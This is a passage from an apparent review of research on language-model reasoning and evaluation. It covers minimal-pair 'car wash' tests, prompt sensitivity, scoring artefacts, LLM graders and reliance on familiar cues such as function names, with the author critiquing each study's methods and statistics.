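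| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.897 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.857 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.826 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.819 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 |
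| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 |

All ten models applied absent requirements more often than they missed real ones, so an ordinary test with only the Active questions would have overstated the performance of every model. It would also have ranked them differently. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first on the Active questions alone but fourth when both versions count. GPT-5.4 falls from seventh to ninth, and DeepSeek R1 rises from fifth to second.

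Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters, and the difference is too small to mean much, since its score's margin of error runs from 0.82 to 0.92. The human score is also biased upward, because the researchers chose the questions using the same people's answers. They kept a scenario only if at least four out of five raters agreed on each version, so the raters could not have scored below 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, however they did on the discarded scenarios. A new group of people would probably do somewhat worse on the same questions, and more of the models might then match them.

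Li and colleagues summarise their results by saying that the requirement nudges decisions but does not govern them. That summary fits the distance experiments better than these pairs. DeepSeek V4 Pro usually made the right choice in both versions of 88 of the 100 scenarios, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 81. Neither a fixed preference nor a rule such as "if it's close, walk" could produce this result. The summary fits Llama 4 Scout much better, as it usually chose correctly in both versions of 41 scenarios.

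In the other 19 scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 stuck with the cautious option after the reason for it was gone. This doesn't necessarily show a lack of understanding. Driving to buy a gift card wastes a little fuel, but walking to have a car washed achieves nothing. An adviser who wasn't sure what the questioner needed might reasonably prefer to risk the unnecessary drive, but balanced accuracy counts both mistakes equally. Asking the models directly whether the requirement applied would help show whether they were being cautious or had failed to notice that the facts had changed.

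Questions like the original one were still the hardest. When an object had to be at the destination, the models chose correctly 73 percent of the time on average, compared with 92 percent or more for every other type. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose driving only 46 percent of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that leading models have not solved the car wash problem. However, the models differed widely on these questions. Llama 4 Scout was right 28 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 47 percent, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 were right 96 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were always right.

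### Prompts that seem to fix the problem

If a model has the knowledge to answer the car wash question but gets it wrong, a better prompt might help. Jo (2026) tested this in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times with each of several prompts. With no other instructions, the model never recommended driving.

Jo then had the model answer under the headings Situation, Task, Action and Result, a template known as STAR that job candidates often use in interviews. With the template, the model was right 85 percent of the time. When Jo instead told it that the user was at home and the car was parked in the driveway, the score rose only to 30 percent, so the missing facts were not the main problem. With both the template and the facts, the model was right 95 percent of the time.

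Jo thinks the Task heading made the difference. In all 17 right answers the model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash, and in all three wrong ones it had described the task in terms of the person. When the model got the question wrong without the template, Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner was walking, and the model corrected itself 95 percent of the time. That question gives a strong hint, but the result still counts against Wunderlich's claim that the correct answer "isn't accessible" to the models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, that never got it right in Opper's test.

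The improvement did not carry over to a longer prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the template in a ten-line prompt, the model answered correctly in all 100 attempts. Jo then put the same template in the prompt for an interview-coaching program called InterviewMate, which runs to more than 60 lines. The model answered correctly in none of 20 attempts with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another.

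Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to state its answer before working through the template. In one separate trial, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", then filled in the template, wrote that the car had to be at the car wash, and ended by recommending driving. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because with the profile that produced no right answers, none of the 20 responses mentioned at any point that the car had to be there. The long prompt also included instructions to play a job candidate and to keep most answers to between 30 and 60 words, which may have left little room for reasoning. Jo did not test Claude Sonnet 4.6 without the template, so we don't know how much the template helped it.

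Neither study included a question like the one about the gift card, so a prompt that made the model always favour driving would have scored as well as one that made it think about where the car needed to be. Li and colleagues checked for this with three similar prompts, which asked models to think step by step, to list the conditions needed to achieve the goal, or to break the goal into steps. They tested each prompt on four models, using both versions of the 100 scenarios.

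Breaking the goal into steps raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.04, the only clear improvement among the twelve combinations. Half of the estimates were slightly negative. Listing conditions made GPT-5.4 apply absent requirements about 5 percentage points more often. An ordinary test could miss this harm because the model's accuracy on Active questions hardly changed. A fourth prompt, which asked the model to imagine that the most noticeable resource or place was missing, cut DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53 but left its accuracy on Active questions almost unchanged.

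On the earlier set of 500 prompts, listing conditions had seemed to help. The share of prompts answered correctly ten times out of ten rose from 65.8 to 74.8 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 51.2 to 57.8 percent for Llama 4 Scout. But Llama's share fell from 66.9 to 57.0 percent on the prompts where the hidden requirement applied, so all of its improvement came from the other prompts. GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds of prompt, so one-sided scoring cannot explain why its gain disappeared on the 100 pairs. The two sets also differ in their scenarios, answer format and scoring method.

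These results give good reason to doubt any fix that researchers have tested only on questions like the original one. They do not rule out that prompting can help, because Li and colleagues tried only one wording of each prompt on four models, and nobody has tested Jo's template on pairs. Stating the requirement did help the weaker models. For instance, adding that the couch was far too heavy to carry worked better than adding that it had a light gray cover. Across the scenarios, relevant statements like this one raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 percentage points more than irrelevant ones did.

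### When the grader makes the same mistake

Researchers often use one language model to grade the answers of another. Li and colleagues found that this can fail badly on paired questions. They had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers whose correctness they already knew. It made no mistakes when it saw only the question, the right answer and the model's response. When they added a note about the requirement, written for the Active version, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to Removed questions as wrong. The grader was enforcing a requirement that no longer applied, which is the mistake the test is meant to detect.

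This casts some doubt on an earlier experiment by three of the same researchers. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested the same four kinds of prompt on ten models and reported that accuracy on Removed questions fell by about 40 percentage points on average. A single model, Qwen3-32B, graded every answer. On the 100 pairs, where no language model did the grading, the three ordinary prompts never changed accuracy on Removed questions by more than 5 points. The earlier experiment also used different questions, so the grader may not be the only reason for the gap.

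### Knowing a requirement and using it

The title of that earlier study claims that models know the requirement. To test this, Li, Krishnan and Padman trained probes on the internal activity of two open-weight models. The probes correctly classified prompts as Active or Removed 94.5 percent of the time in Qwen3-14B and 88 percent in GPT-OSS-20B. However, the pairs were not yet minimal, so the probes may have picked up other differences in wording.

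They then copied internal activity from a prompt that stated the requirement into one that left it unstated. This raised the log-odds of the right answer by 6.4 in Qwen3-14B, a large change, but had almost no effect in GPT-OSS-20B. So "it knows but doesn't use what it knows" may describe Qwen3-14B, but there is less reason to think it describes GPT-OSS-20B.

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) asked models directly for the knowledge they seemed to lack. They wrote 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling up an electric car at a petrol station, and surrounded the impossible part with numbers that made the request look like a calculation. Models missed the problem more often when a request contained more numbers.

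In some responses, the model noticed the problem but went along with the request anyway. Wu and colleagues took these cases from four models and asked about the underlying fact on its own. More than 90 percent of the new responses were right. The researchers conclude that the original request suppresses knowledge the models already have. But they asked again only where the model had shown some awareness of the problem, so the result is much weaker evidence about responses that never mentioned it. Those responses were more common for ten of the twelve models tested.

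The same study found that short instructions, such as telling the model to check first whether the task is possible, made models much better at spotting impossible requests. But the study did not include matching requests that are possible, so a model that became more likely to call any request impossible would also have appeared to improve.

### Newer models

Wu and colleagues also tested two models released in April 2026, after the question had spread. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly rejected 54.8 percent of the impossible requests, compared with 44.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 rejected 45.5 percent, compared with 41.2 percent for GPT-5.4. The researchers kept rewriting the requests until they sounded natural and a strong model still got them wrong, so these scores don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. Still, this kind of mistake seems to have become somewhat less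 common from one version to the next.

The car wash question has become a poor test of newer models because they may have read about it. In a later poll by Opper, *I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50m away*, six models had to choose between walking and taking the car, and all six chose the car. Claude Opus 4.6 called the distance a red herring. Perplexity's Sonar Pro, which had been right only four times out of ten in the original test, referred to the "AI car wash test" by name, explained why models fail it and listed two that pass.

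Minimal pairs offer some protection against memorisation. A model that has only memorised the answer "drive" will also give it when the errand is to buy the gift card, so its selectivity will not rise.

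## Whether sensitivity to wording shows a lack of understanding

Prompt sensitivity is the degree to which a model's answers vary when only the wording of the prompt changes. The usual argument that it shows a lack of understanding is that anyone who understands two prompts with the same meaning should give both the same answer. A model that gets one right and the other wrong seems to have reacted to the words and missed the question. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026), a review of OpenAI's models, lists prompt sensitivity among the limitations that every generation has shared.

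But a changed answer may not show a lack of understanding, because the edit may have changed the meaning or the researchers may have misread the answer.

### Early findings

*Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021), an early study, found that models were not sensitive enough to wording. Webson and Pavlick asked models to decide whether one sentence implies another, and wrote more than 30 templates for presenting the sentences. Some templates asked the right question, such as "Can we infer that...?" Others asked whether the text was sports news, or inserted a remark about cooking with bonito flakes. The researchers then trained the models on between 4 and 256 examples written in one of these templates.

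The models learned just as fast with irrelevant instructions as with proper ones, though some misleading instructions slowed them down. GPT-3, which got 16 examples in its prompt instead of extra training, did equally well with proper, irrelevant and misleading instructions. A person with a few dozen solved examples might also work out the task and ignore an irrelevant or misleading instruction. But the smaller version of T0, a model trained to follow instructions, did about as well with misleading instructions as with proper ones even without examples. A larger version trained on more tasks did better with proper instructions.

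In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing, capital letters, and whether a colon or a dash followed the word "Answer". They tried ten formats on each of 53 tasks. The median accuracy gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. Larger models, more examples in the prompt and training on instructions did not remove the effect.

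Formats that suited one model often did not suit another, so the choice of format could determine which model seemed better. When the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2 were compared, a model that won by at least 2 points in one format had a 14 percent chance of losing by at least 2 points in another.

### How much of the effect comes from scoring

Sclar and colleagues mostly scored a model by checking which of the permitted answers it gave the highest probability. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that such rigid scoring creates much of the sensitivity that researchers attribute to the models. One of the paper's templates asks for a reply of the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that obeys will begin with "I", so the probability that its first word is "A" or "B" is a poor guide to which option it prefers. Scoring by matching words can also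 penalize correct answers. If the expected answer is "50 years", a common scoring rule gives "Fifty years" half marks.

The researchers tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each. They scored the answers by the usual rigid methods and also had another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each answer matched the correct one. The two scoring methods differed most on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under rigid scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25 percent, the level expected from guessing, to 90 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.28 across the templates. With the AI judge, the standard deviation fell to 0.005.

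The paper also reports that accuracy under the judge still varied by 0.17, but this must be a mistake. If the best and worst of 12 scores are 0.17 apart, the standard deviation is at least about 0.035, even if the other ten are exactly halfway between them. The reported standard deviation is smaller than that, and it is the more trustworthy figure because it also appears in a separate table of results. It implies a range of at most about 0.025.

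Rankings of the models also became steadier. Hua and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two templates rank the models identically. For *K* models it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*K*(*K*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. These are the averages over all pairs of templates for the four open-weight models:

| Benchmark | Rigid scoring | AI judge |
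|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |

With four models, swapping two adjacent models lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.8. So the rankings on ARC-Challenge hardly changed between templates, but those on GPQA still changed a good deal. The paper's headline figure for GPQA under the judge is 0.90, but that includes three proprietary models.

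Two further results support the criticism of rigid scoring. On competition mathematics problems, where the conventional scoring program can recognise equivalent formulas, its rankings were about as steady as the judge's. The judge also reduced the variation for two older models, from 0.14 to 0.02 for Llama-2, so the improvement isn't limited to newer models.

Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) tested the criticism differently in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, by training models on the same knowledge in different words. One model learned from English text and another from a Spanish translation of it. When the models answered easy science questions by choosing the most probable option, the English model scored 71.6 percent and the Spanish model 66.3 percent. When they had to write out their answers, they scored 33.1 and 33.2 percent.

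To fix this, the researchers wrote several paraphrases of every option and scored each option by its most probable paraphrase, which brought the gaps between matched models below one point. Paraphrasing only the correct option raised accuracy by about 8 points or more. The researchers take this as a sign that the original wording had hidden some of the models' knowledge. This result is weaker evidence, because giving only the correct option several chances at a high score would raise accuracy even if the model knew nothing.

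An AI judge might be sensitive to wording too. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 50 prompts for such judges and tested whether six features of the wording, such as length or the role assigned to the judge, could explain how well different judges agreed. None did better than chance. Hua and colleagues guarded against this sensitivity by using a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, which gave nearly the same results, and by having people check a sample of the answers.

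### Steady averages and changing answers

The human check is also the best evidence against the claim that prompt sensitivity is mostly an artefact. Three students marked one model's answers as right or wrong for 50 questions from each benchmark, under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same under every template for 73 percent of the questions, including 86 percent of those from ARC-Challenge but only 52 percent of those from GPQA, the hardest of the multiple-choice sets. Hua and colleagues call these rates high. But the verdict on roughly one question in four changed at least once, although the templates differed only in the wording of the instructions.

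This is compatible with a steady average, because gains and losses can cancel out. Suppose a model answers five questions in two wordings:

| Question | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right |
| 2 | right | right |
| 3 | right | wrong |
| 4 | wrong | right |
| 5 | wrong | wrong |

The model's accuracy was 60 percent with each wording, but two of its five answers switched between right and wrong. It answered only 40 percent of the questions correctly in both wordings, and 80 percent correctly in at least one.

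Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, found this pattern in 13 models. They paraphrased the questions and discarded any paraphrase that failed either of two automatic checks of its meaning. They also had the models always choose the most probable next token, so random sampling could not affect the answers. Average accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points, but the verdict on the original question differed from the most common verdict across all its wordings for up to 23 percent of questions. For Qwen-3 1.7B on questions about popular misconceptions, the verdicts differed for 23 percent of questions while accuracy did not change.

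Some of these changes are less serious than they sound. On the two sets of factual questions, each answer was graded as right, wrong or "not attempted". The grade for Qwen-3 1.7B also changed on 22 percent of the questions in SimpleQA, the harder set, but the model got only about 1 percent of them right. Nearly all the changes must therefore have been between a wrong answer and no answer.

A few of the paraphrases may also have changed the question. People judged that between 92 and 98 percent of a sample had exactly the same meaning as the original. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, average accuracy over the different wordings was 3 to 6 points lower than on the originals for all 13 models, both strong and weak. A few faulty paraphrases would cause such a drop, but so would memorization of the original wording during training. Faghih and colleagues report that a stricter check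 of the paraphrases did not change their conclusions.

Larger models were more consistent, and so were models that wrote out their reasoning. GPT-4.1's usual verdict differed from its original one on 3 percent of the GSM8K problems, compared with 18 percent for the smallest Qwen-3 model. But even GPT-4.1 had at least one conflicting verdict on 15 percent of the problems. *Brittlebench* (2026), which separates variation caused by wording from variation caused by difficult questions, also found that wording still affects larger models and reasoning models.

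Faghih and colleagues think that a model that answers a question correctly in at least one wording often has the knowledge but doesn't retrieve it reliably. To improve retrieval, they had models paraphrase each SimpleQA question before answering. Six of seven models got more questions right, but mostly because they attempted more. GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9.2 to 12.3 percent of questions, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5 to 68.2 percent, so a smaller share of the answers it gave were correct. Paraphrasing helped GPT-4.1 more clearly, since its right answers rose by 2.4 points and its wrong answers barely rose.

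Newer studies show the same contrast between averages and single answers. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) found that rewording made no detectable difference to the accuracy of four systems that answer questions about microscope slides, though it changed between 8 and 23 percent of their answers. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four models on 262 reworded dilemmas and found no reliable change in how often they chose each kind of option. This suggests that the models' overall tendencies are stable, but it doesn't show how many individual choices changed.

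### Counting the changes

The same model can look steady or erratic depending on the measure a study uses. The share of questions with at least one changed answer rises with the number of paraphrases, because each paraphrase is another chance for the answer to change. In *PSF-Med* (2026), a model that reads chest X-rays changed at least one answer on 12.4 percent of questions when each question had three paraphrases. A single paraphrase changed the answer only 4.8 percent of the time, and that rate stayed the same regardless of the number of paraphrases.

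Hua and colleagues' figure of 73 percent is therefore a strict test, because one odd verdict in 12 is enough to fail it. They also report a statistic called Fleiss' κ:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The overall κ of 0.81 means that two templates picked at random gave different verdicts on at most about 9.5 percent of questions. With two possible verdicts, the disagreement expected by chance is at most one half, so the limit is 0.19 × 0.5 = 0.095. For GPQA, where κ was 0.67, the limit is about 16.5 percent.

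If a model chooses its words partly at random, its answers will also vary when the prompt stays exactly the same. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) allows for this by giving each of five paraphrases 100 times and subtracting the variation that chance would produce:

variance due to wording = variance between paraphrases − *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*

where *p* is the average rate of a given answer and *n* is the number of trials for each paraphrase. With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 100, chance alone gives a standard deviation of 0.05. Rates of 45 and 55 percent for two paraphrases would then be no sign of sensitivity to wording.

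### Synonyms, grammar and vague requests

If models rely mainly on particular words, replacing words should do more harm than rearranging them. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of edit on 23 models. A language model rewrote each test twice, once by replacing words with synonyms and once by changing the grammar, for instance by turning active sentences into passive ones. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.72 points on average and grammatical changes by 1.64. The difference was smaller on a reading test, where the drops were 3.38 and 2.72 points.

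Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface patterns of words than on abstract knowledge of language. But their own example replaces the names of theories with synonyms, which removes information. The question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The edited version changes the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", and another option from "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". A psychology student might hesitate too, but the researchers did not test people.

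Faulty synonyms could also explain why larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU, where the correlation between size and loss was 0.84. Models that know the technical terms can lose more accuracy when synonyms replace those terms. The smallest model scored only 13 percent to begin with, so it had little accuracy to lose. On the other two tests, larger models tended to lose less.

The small effect of grammatical changes is also ambiguous. The models may follow the grammar well, or they may ignore it and choose the option most closely associated with words like "Maslow" and "survival", in which case their answers would be just as steady. To tell these apart, researchers would need edits that change both the grammar and the right answer, like swapping the judge and the actor in the sentences that BERT failed on.

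The largest of these studies, by Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, used 12,000 instructions in 11 versions each, or 132,000 prompts in all. One model, Qwen-plus, responded to them and another, Grok-4-fast, scored the responses from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average scores also had steadier scores:

average score = 93.60 − 1.083 × standard deviation

This line accounts for 70 percent of the variation in average scores. Xie and colleagues call it a scaling law, but some of the relationship follows from arithmetic. Eleven scores of 90 have an average of 90 and a standard deviation of 0. If one drops to 20, the average falls to 83.6 and the standard deviation rises to 20. Scores also cannot go above 100, so the scores for an instruction that averages 95 have little room to vary.

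The study does not isolate wording either, because only some of the rewrites keep the meaning. Others add unrelated background, introduce typing errors or make the request vaguer, and a careful person would also respond differently to a vaguer request. To reduce the variation, the researchers had a program make the prompts more specific, for example by replacing "Check the inputs" with "Validate function parameters". They report that scores on programming tasks then varied 40.7 percent less. This may have helped because the new prompts leave less to guess, which suggests that some apparent sensitivity comes from requests with several reasonable readings.

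### Liu and Chu's explanation

None of these experiments explains why two prompts with the same meaning lead to different answers. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, look for the reason in the vectors a network computes as it reads a prompt. Let *h*₀ and *h*₁ be the vectors for two such prompts at some layer, and let *p*(*h*) be the probability that the model gives to a particular next token, such as the letter of the right option, when the vector at that layer is *h*.

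The gradient, *g*, is a list of numbers that describes how steeply log *p* changes as each number in *h*₀ changes. If the two vectors are close together, a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats a curve as a straight line over a short distance, gives

log *p*(*h*₁) − log *p*(*h*₀) ≈ *g* · (*h*₁ − *h*₀)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side cannot be larger than the length of *g* times the distance between the vectors:

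|log *p*(*h*₁) − log *p*(*h*₀)| ≤ ‖*g*‖ × ‖*h*₁ − *h*₀‖

Rewording a prompt can change a model's output by at most the gradient times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two versions, just as walking on a hillside can change your height by at most the steepness of the slope times the distance you walk. Liu and Chu found that in Llama-3.2-3B the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not fast enough to stop the limit from rising. By contrast, an image classifier brought pictures of the same kind of object closer together through most of its layers. Liu and Chu think language models are sensitive to wording because they fail to group prompts by meaning.

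However, log *p* may change little even when the limit is high. Suppose *g* = (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, and the two prompts' vectors are 5 units apart, so the limit is 2.5. If the difference between the vectors is (3, 4), log *p* changes by the full 2.5. If it is (4, −3), the change is 0.3 × 4 − 0.4 × 3 = 0, like walking along the hillside without going up or down. A model could therefore store the exact wording, which it needs for tasks such as quoting, in directions that do not affect its answer.

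The formula is also least reliable in the cases that matter most to Liu and Chu, because it assumes that the two vectors are close, and their main finding is that the vectors move far apart. They acknowledge that the straight-line approximation may introduce errors.

Liu and Chu also tested the explanation by replacing one prompt's vector with the other's partway through the network. In Qwen1.5-4B, the log probability of the right answer originally differed by 2.49 on average between two prompts with the same meaning, which corresponds to a twelvefold difference in probability. The difference fell to 1.66 when they replaced the vector a quarter of the way through the network, 1.06 at halfway and 0.73 at three quarters. This confirms that the effect of wording passes through these vectors. But anything that affects the answer has to pass through the network's internal activity, so the result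 does little to show why the vectors differ or whether the model has misunderstood either prompt.

Their measure also has the weakness that Hua and colleagues criticised. Some of the 12 templates end with "Answer:" and others end with the last option. After "Answer:", a model might give the letters A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Without it, the model might be ten times less likely to begin with a letter, giving probabilities of 0.06, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. The log probability of A then falls by 2.3, although A is still three times as likely as B and six times as likely as C or D. This could help explain why, in most of the models tested, the template influenced the scores for the next token more than the question did.

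Liu and Chu studied models with at most 4 billion parameters. Other research casts doubt on the claim that language models do not group prompts by meaning. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) clustered the internal activity of eight models as they solved mathematics problems. In seven of them, a paraphrased problem stayed in the same cluster 70 to 84 percent of the time. Asking for a different solution method moved the problem to another cluster 60 to 96 percent of the time. Two prompts can be far apart in the full vector space and still share the features that matter for the solution.

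### Unreliable or uncomprehending?

A changed answer is weak evidence of misunderstanding if the model was almost undecided. If it gives one option a probability of 0.51 and another 0.49, a small change in wording can reverse its choice. This would explain why Gemma-2's verdicts changed much more often on graduate-level questions than on school science. It may have understood many of the harder questions without knowing the answers. Such changes make a model unreliable and show that some of its right answers were lucky, but they do not show that it misread the question.

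An answer that changes with the wording is stronger evidence against understanding when the question is easy and the model clearly has the knowledge. Even then, scattered errors may be slips. Errors that follow an irrelevant feature of the prompt are better evidence of a shortcut. For instance, a model might go wrong whenever a wrong option shares a word with the question, or whenever a program contains a misleading function name. The average drop in accuracy can't show this pattern, so researchers need to report which edits changed which answers.

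Giving consistent answers when the wording changes can also be a sign that a model doesn't understand. Of the systems tested on reworded questions about microscope slides, SlideChat changed its answers least. But its accuracy didn't detectably fall when researchers removed the slides, so it was evidently getting many of its answers from something other than the picture. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that some of the models that answered paraphrases most consistently were also among the less accurate. Webson and Pavlick's results also count against understanding, because T0 gave much the same answers whether or not its instructions made sense.

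For the most informative test, researchers would therefore paraphrase both halves of a minimal pair. They could, for example, word the car wash question and its gift card version in ten ways each. A model that usually answered both correctly, with a few scattered mistakes, would have a reliability problem. If its answers depended on the phrasing and hardly at all on the errand, it would be hard to say it understood either question.

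Neither Hua and colleagues nor Kostić and colleagues gave their reworded questions to people, so we don't know how often a person who understands a question would also change their answer.

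## When one familiar cue decides the answer

Changing a couple of names in a prompt can turn a wrong answer into a right one. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's Gemma-3-27B explained an animation program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and then adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) can return any whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma got this range wrong in 26 of 30 answers, giving ranges such as 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the inputs a and b, Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 answers. The names "upper" and "lower" triggered the same mistake, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. So Gemma could work out what the function did, but the names max and min seem to have led it to describe a more common function, one that picks a number between a minimum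 and a maximum.

An anchor is a single salient cue, like these names, that calls up a familiar answer. Anchor dependence is how much an answer depends on the anchor rather than the rest of the prompt. Researchers measure it by removing the anchor or replacing it with something neutral and seeing how much the answers change.

Psychologists use the term "anchoring effect" for something different, in which a suggested value pulls a judgement towards itself by giving people a starting point, not by reminding them of a familiar answer. In a classic experiment, people saw a random number and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. Those who saw 65 estimated 45 percent, and those who saw 10 estimated 25 percent.

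### Fifty programming problems

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, studied function names as cues that models may rely on. They took 50 problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews, and asked six models to solve them in Python: three ordinary language models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and three reasoning models from the same companies. Each prompt contained a description of the problem and starter code, including the name of the function to write. A name such as countSegments can reveal most of the task.

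The researchers made up to ten edits in a row to each description, using one of three methods:

- Deletion: remove a tenth of the words at each step.
- Jargon: replace an ordinary word with an obscure technical one, such as "characters" with "phonemes".
- Flip: replace a word to change the task, such as "max" with "min".

They kept the function's name in some prompts and replaced it with "solved" in others. This produced 11,853 outputs. They ran every program on the original problem's tests, and if it passed, they concluded that the model had fallen back on the familiar solution.

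| Edit | Passed the original tests, name kept | Passed the original tests, name masked |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the words deleted | above 85% | 65% |
| Jargon | 56% | 46% |
| Flip | 46% | 34% |

Deleting most of the description made almost no difference when the name remained, since the models had already failed 8 to 15 percent of the unedited problems.

Such steadiness is good when an edit only adds noise, such as a typo, but it is a fault when the edit flips the task, because a model that always gives the familiar solution will return the largest value when asked for the smallest. Ismailov and Asanova therefore want models to be steady under noise and to change their answers when the meaning changes. They are less clear about deletion, which they call mostly harmless noise while also saying that the models should have failed once so little of the description was left. A good programmer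 might have asked what the task was, but the prompts required code.

### Problems with the scoring

The study counts every program that fails the original tests as a sign that the model adapted, even if the program is also wrong for the new task. A model that misread the flipped problem or wrote a program that crashed gets the same credit as one that solved it. Ismailov and Asanova acknowledge this and say researchers should write new tests for each edited problem.

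A model that passes the original tests has not always ignored the edit, either. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the replacement words, and its instructions for flips were only to change one word subtly so that the old solution would no longer pass. If a new word left the task unchanged, the old solution was still correct. This seems to have happened in the study's main example of jargon. The task was to count the segments in a piece of text, where a segment is an unbroken run of "non-space characters". The edits changed "characters" to "glyphs", "phonemes" and finally "morphemes", and all six models went on splitting the text at the spaces. The number of runs between spaces is the same whatever we call the things in them, though Ismailov and Asanova regard the models' answers as a failure to adapt. One reasoning model repeated the new term, writing "non-space characters (morphemes)", and then produced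 the usual program, which seems a sensible way to read an odd request.

Guessing the task from its name may also be sensible. A programmer given a few scattered words and the name countSegments would probably make the same guess as the models. It is also unclear how many words were left. The results refer to prompts that had lost 90 percent of their words, but according to the method section, each step removed 10 percent of the remaining words. Ten such steps would remove only 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65).

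Masking the name lowered the pass rate after every kind of edit, including deletion, where the original solution was still the best guess. Ismailov and Asanova conclude that masking forces models to look at the problem again, but more careful reading should have widened the gap between deletion and flips, a rough counterpart to selectivity in the car wash tests. The gap instead shrank from 39 points (85 − 46) with the name to 31 points (65 − 34) without it, so masking may have made the models worse at telling noise from a change of meaning. The comparison is only approximate, because some of the tests left out the reasoning models.

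The size of the effect is also uncertain. Ismailov and Asanova put it at 15 to 21 percentage points in one place, 10 to 21 in another and "up to 20" in a third. For flips, they describe the step-by-step curves as only 3 to 6 points apart, although the overall pass rates differ by 12 points. They did not test people, and to save money they ran the reasoning models only with the name masked, so the study cannot show how much those models depend on names.

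The safest conclusion is that a descriptive name helps models reproduce a well-known solution when the rest of the prompt is damaged. Researchers have to compare missing names with misleading ones to find out whether names also override the rest of the prompt.

### Missing names and misleading names

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with four older models in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*. They showed each model a program and two descriptions, one of that program and one of an unrelated program, and asked which fitted. Sometimes they replaced the program's names with neutral ones such as var0, and sometimes with names from the unrelated program, without changing what the code did.

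| Model | Original names | Neutral names | Names from the other program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

The last three models did almost as well with neutral names, so they could recognise the program from its code. Yet misleading names led them to choose the wrong description about a quarter of the time. This is much better evidence that names can override the code than a drop in accuracy after masking, because renaming alone did little harm.

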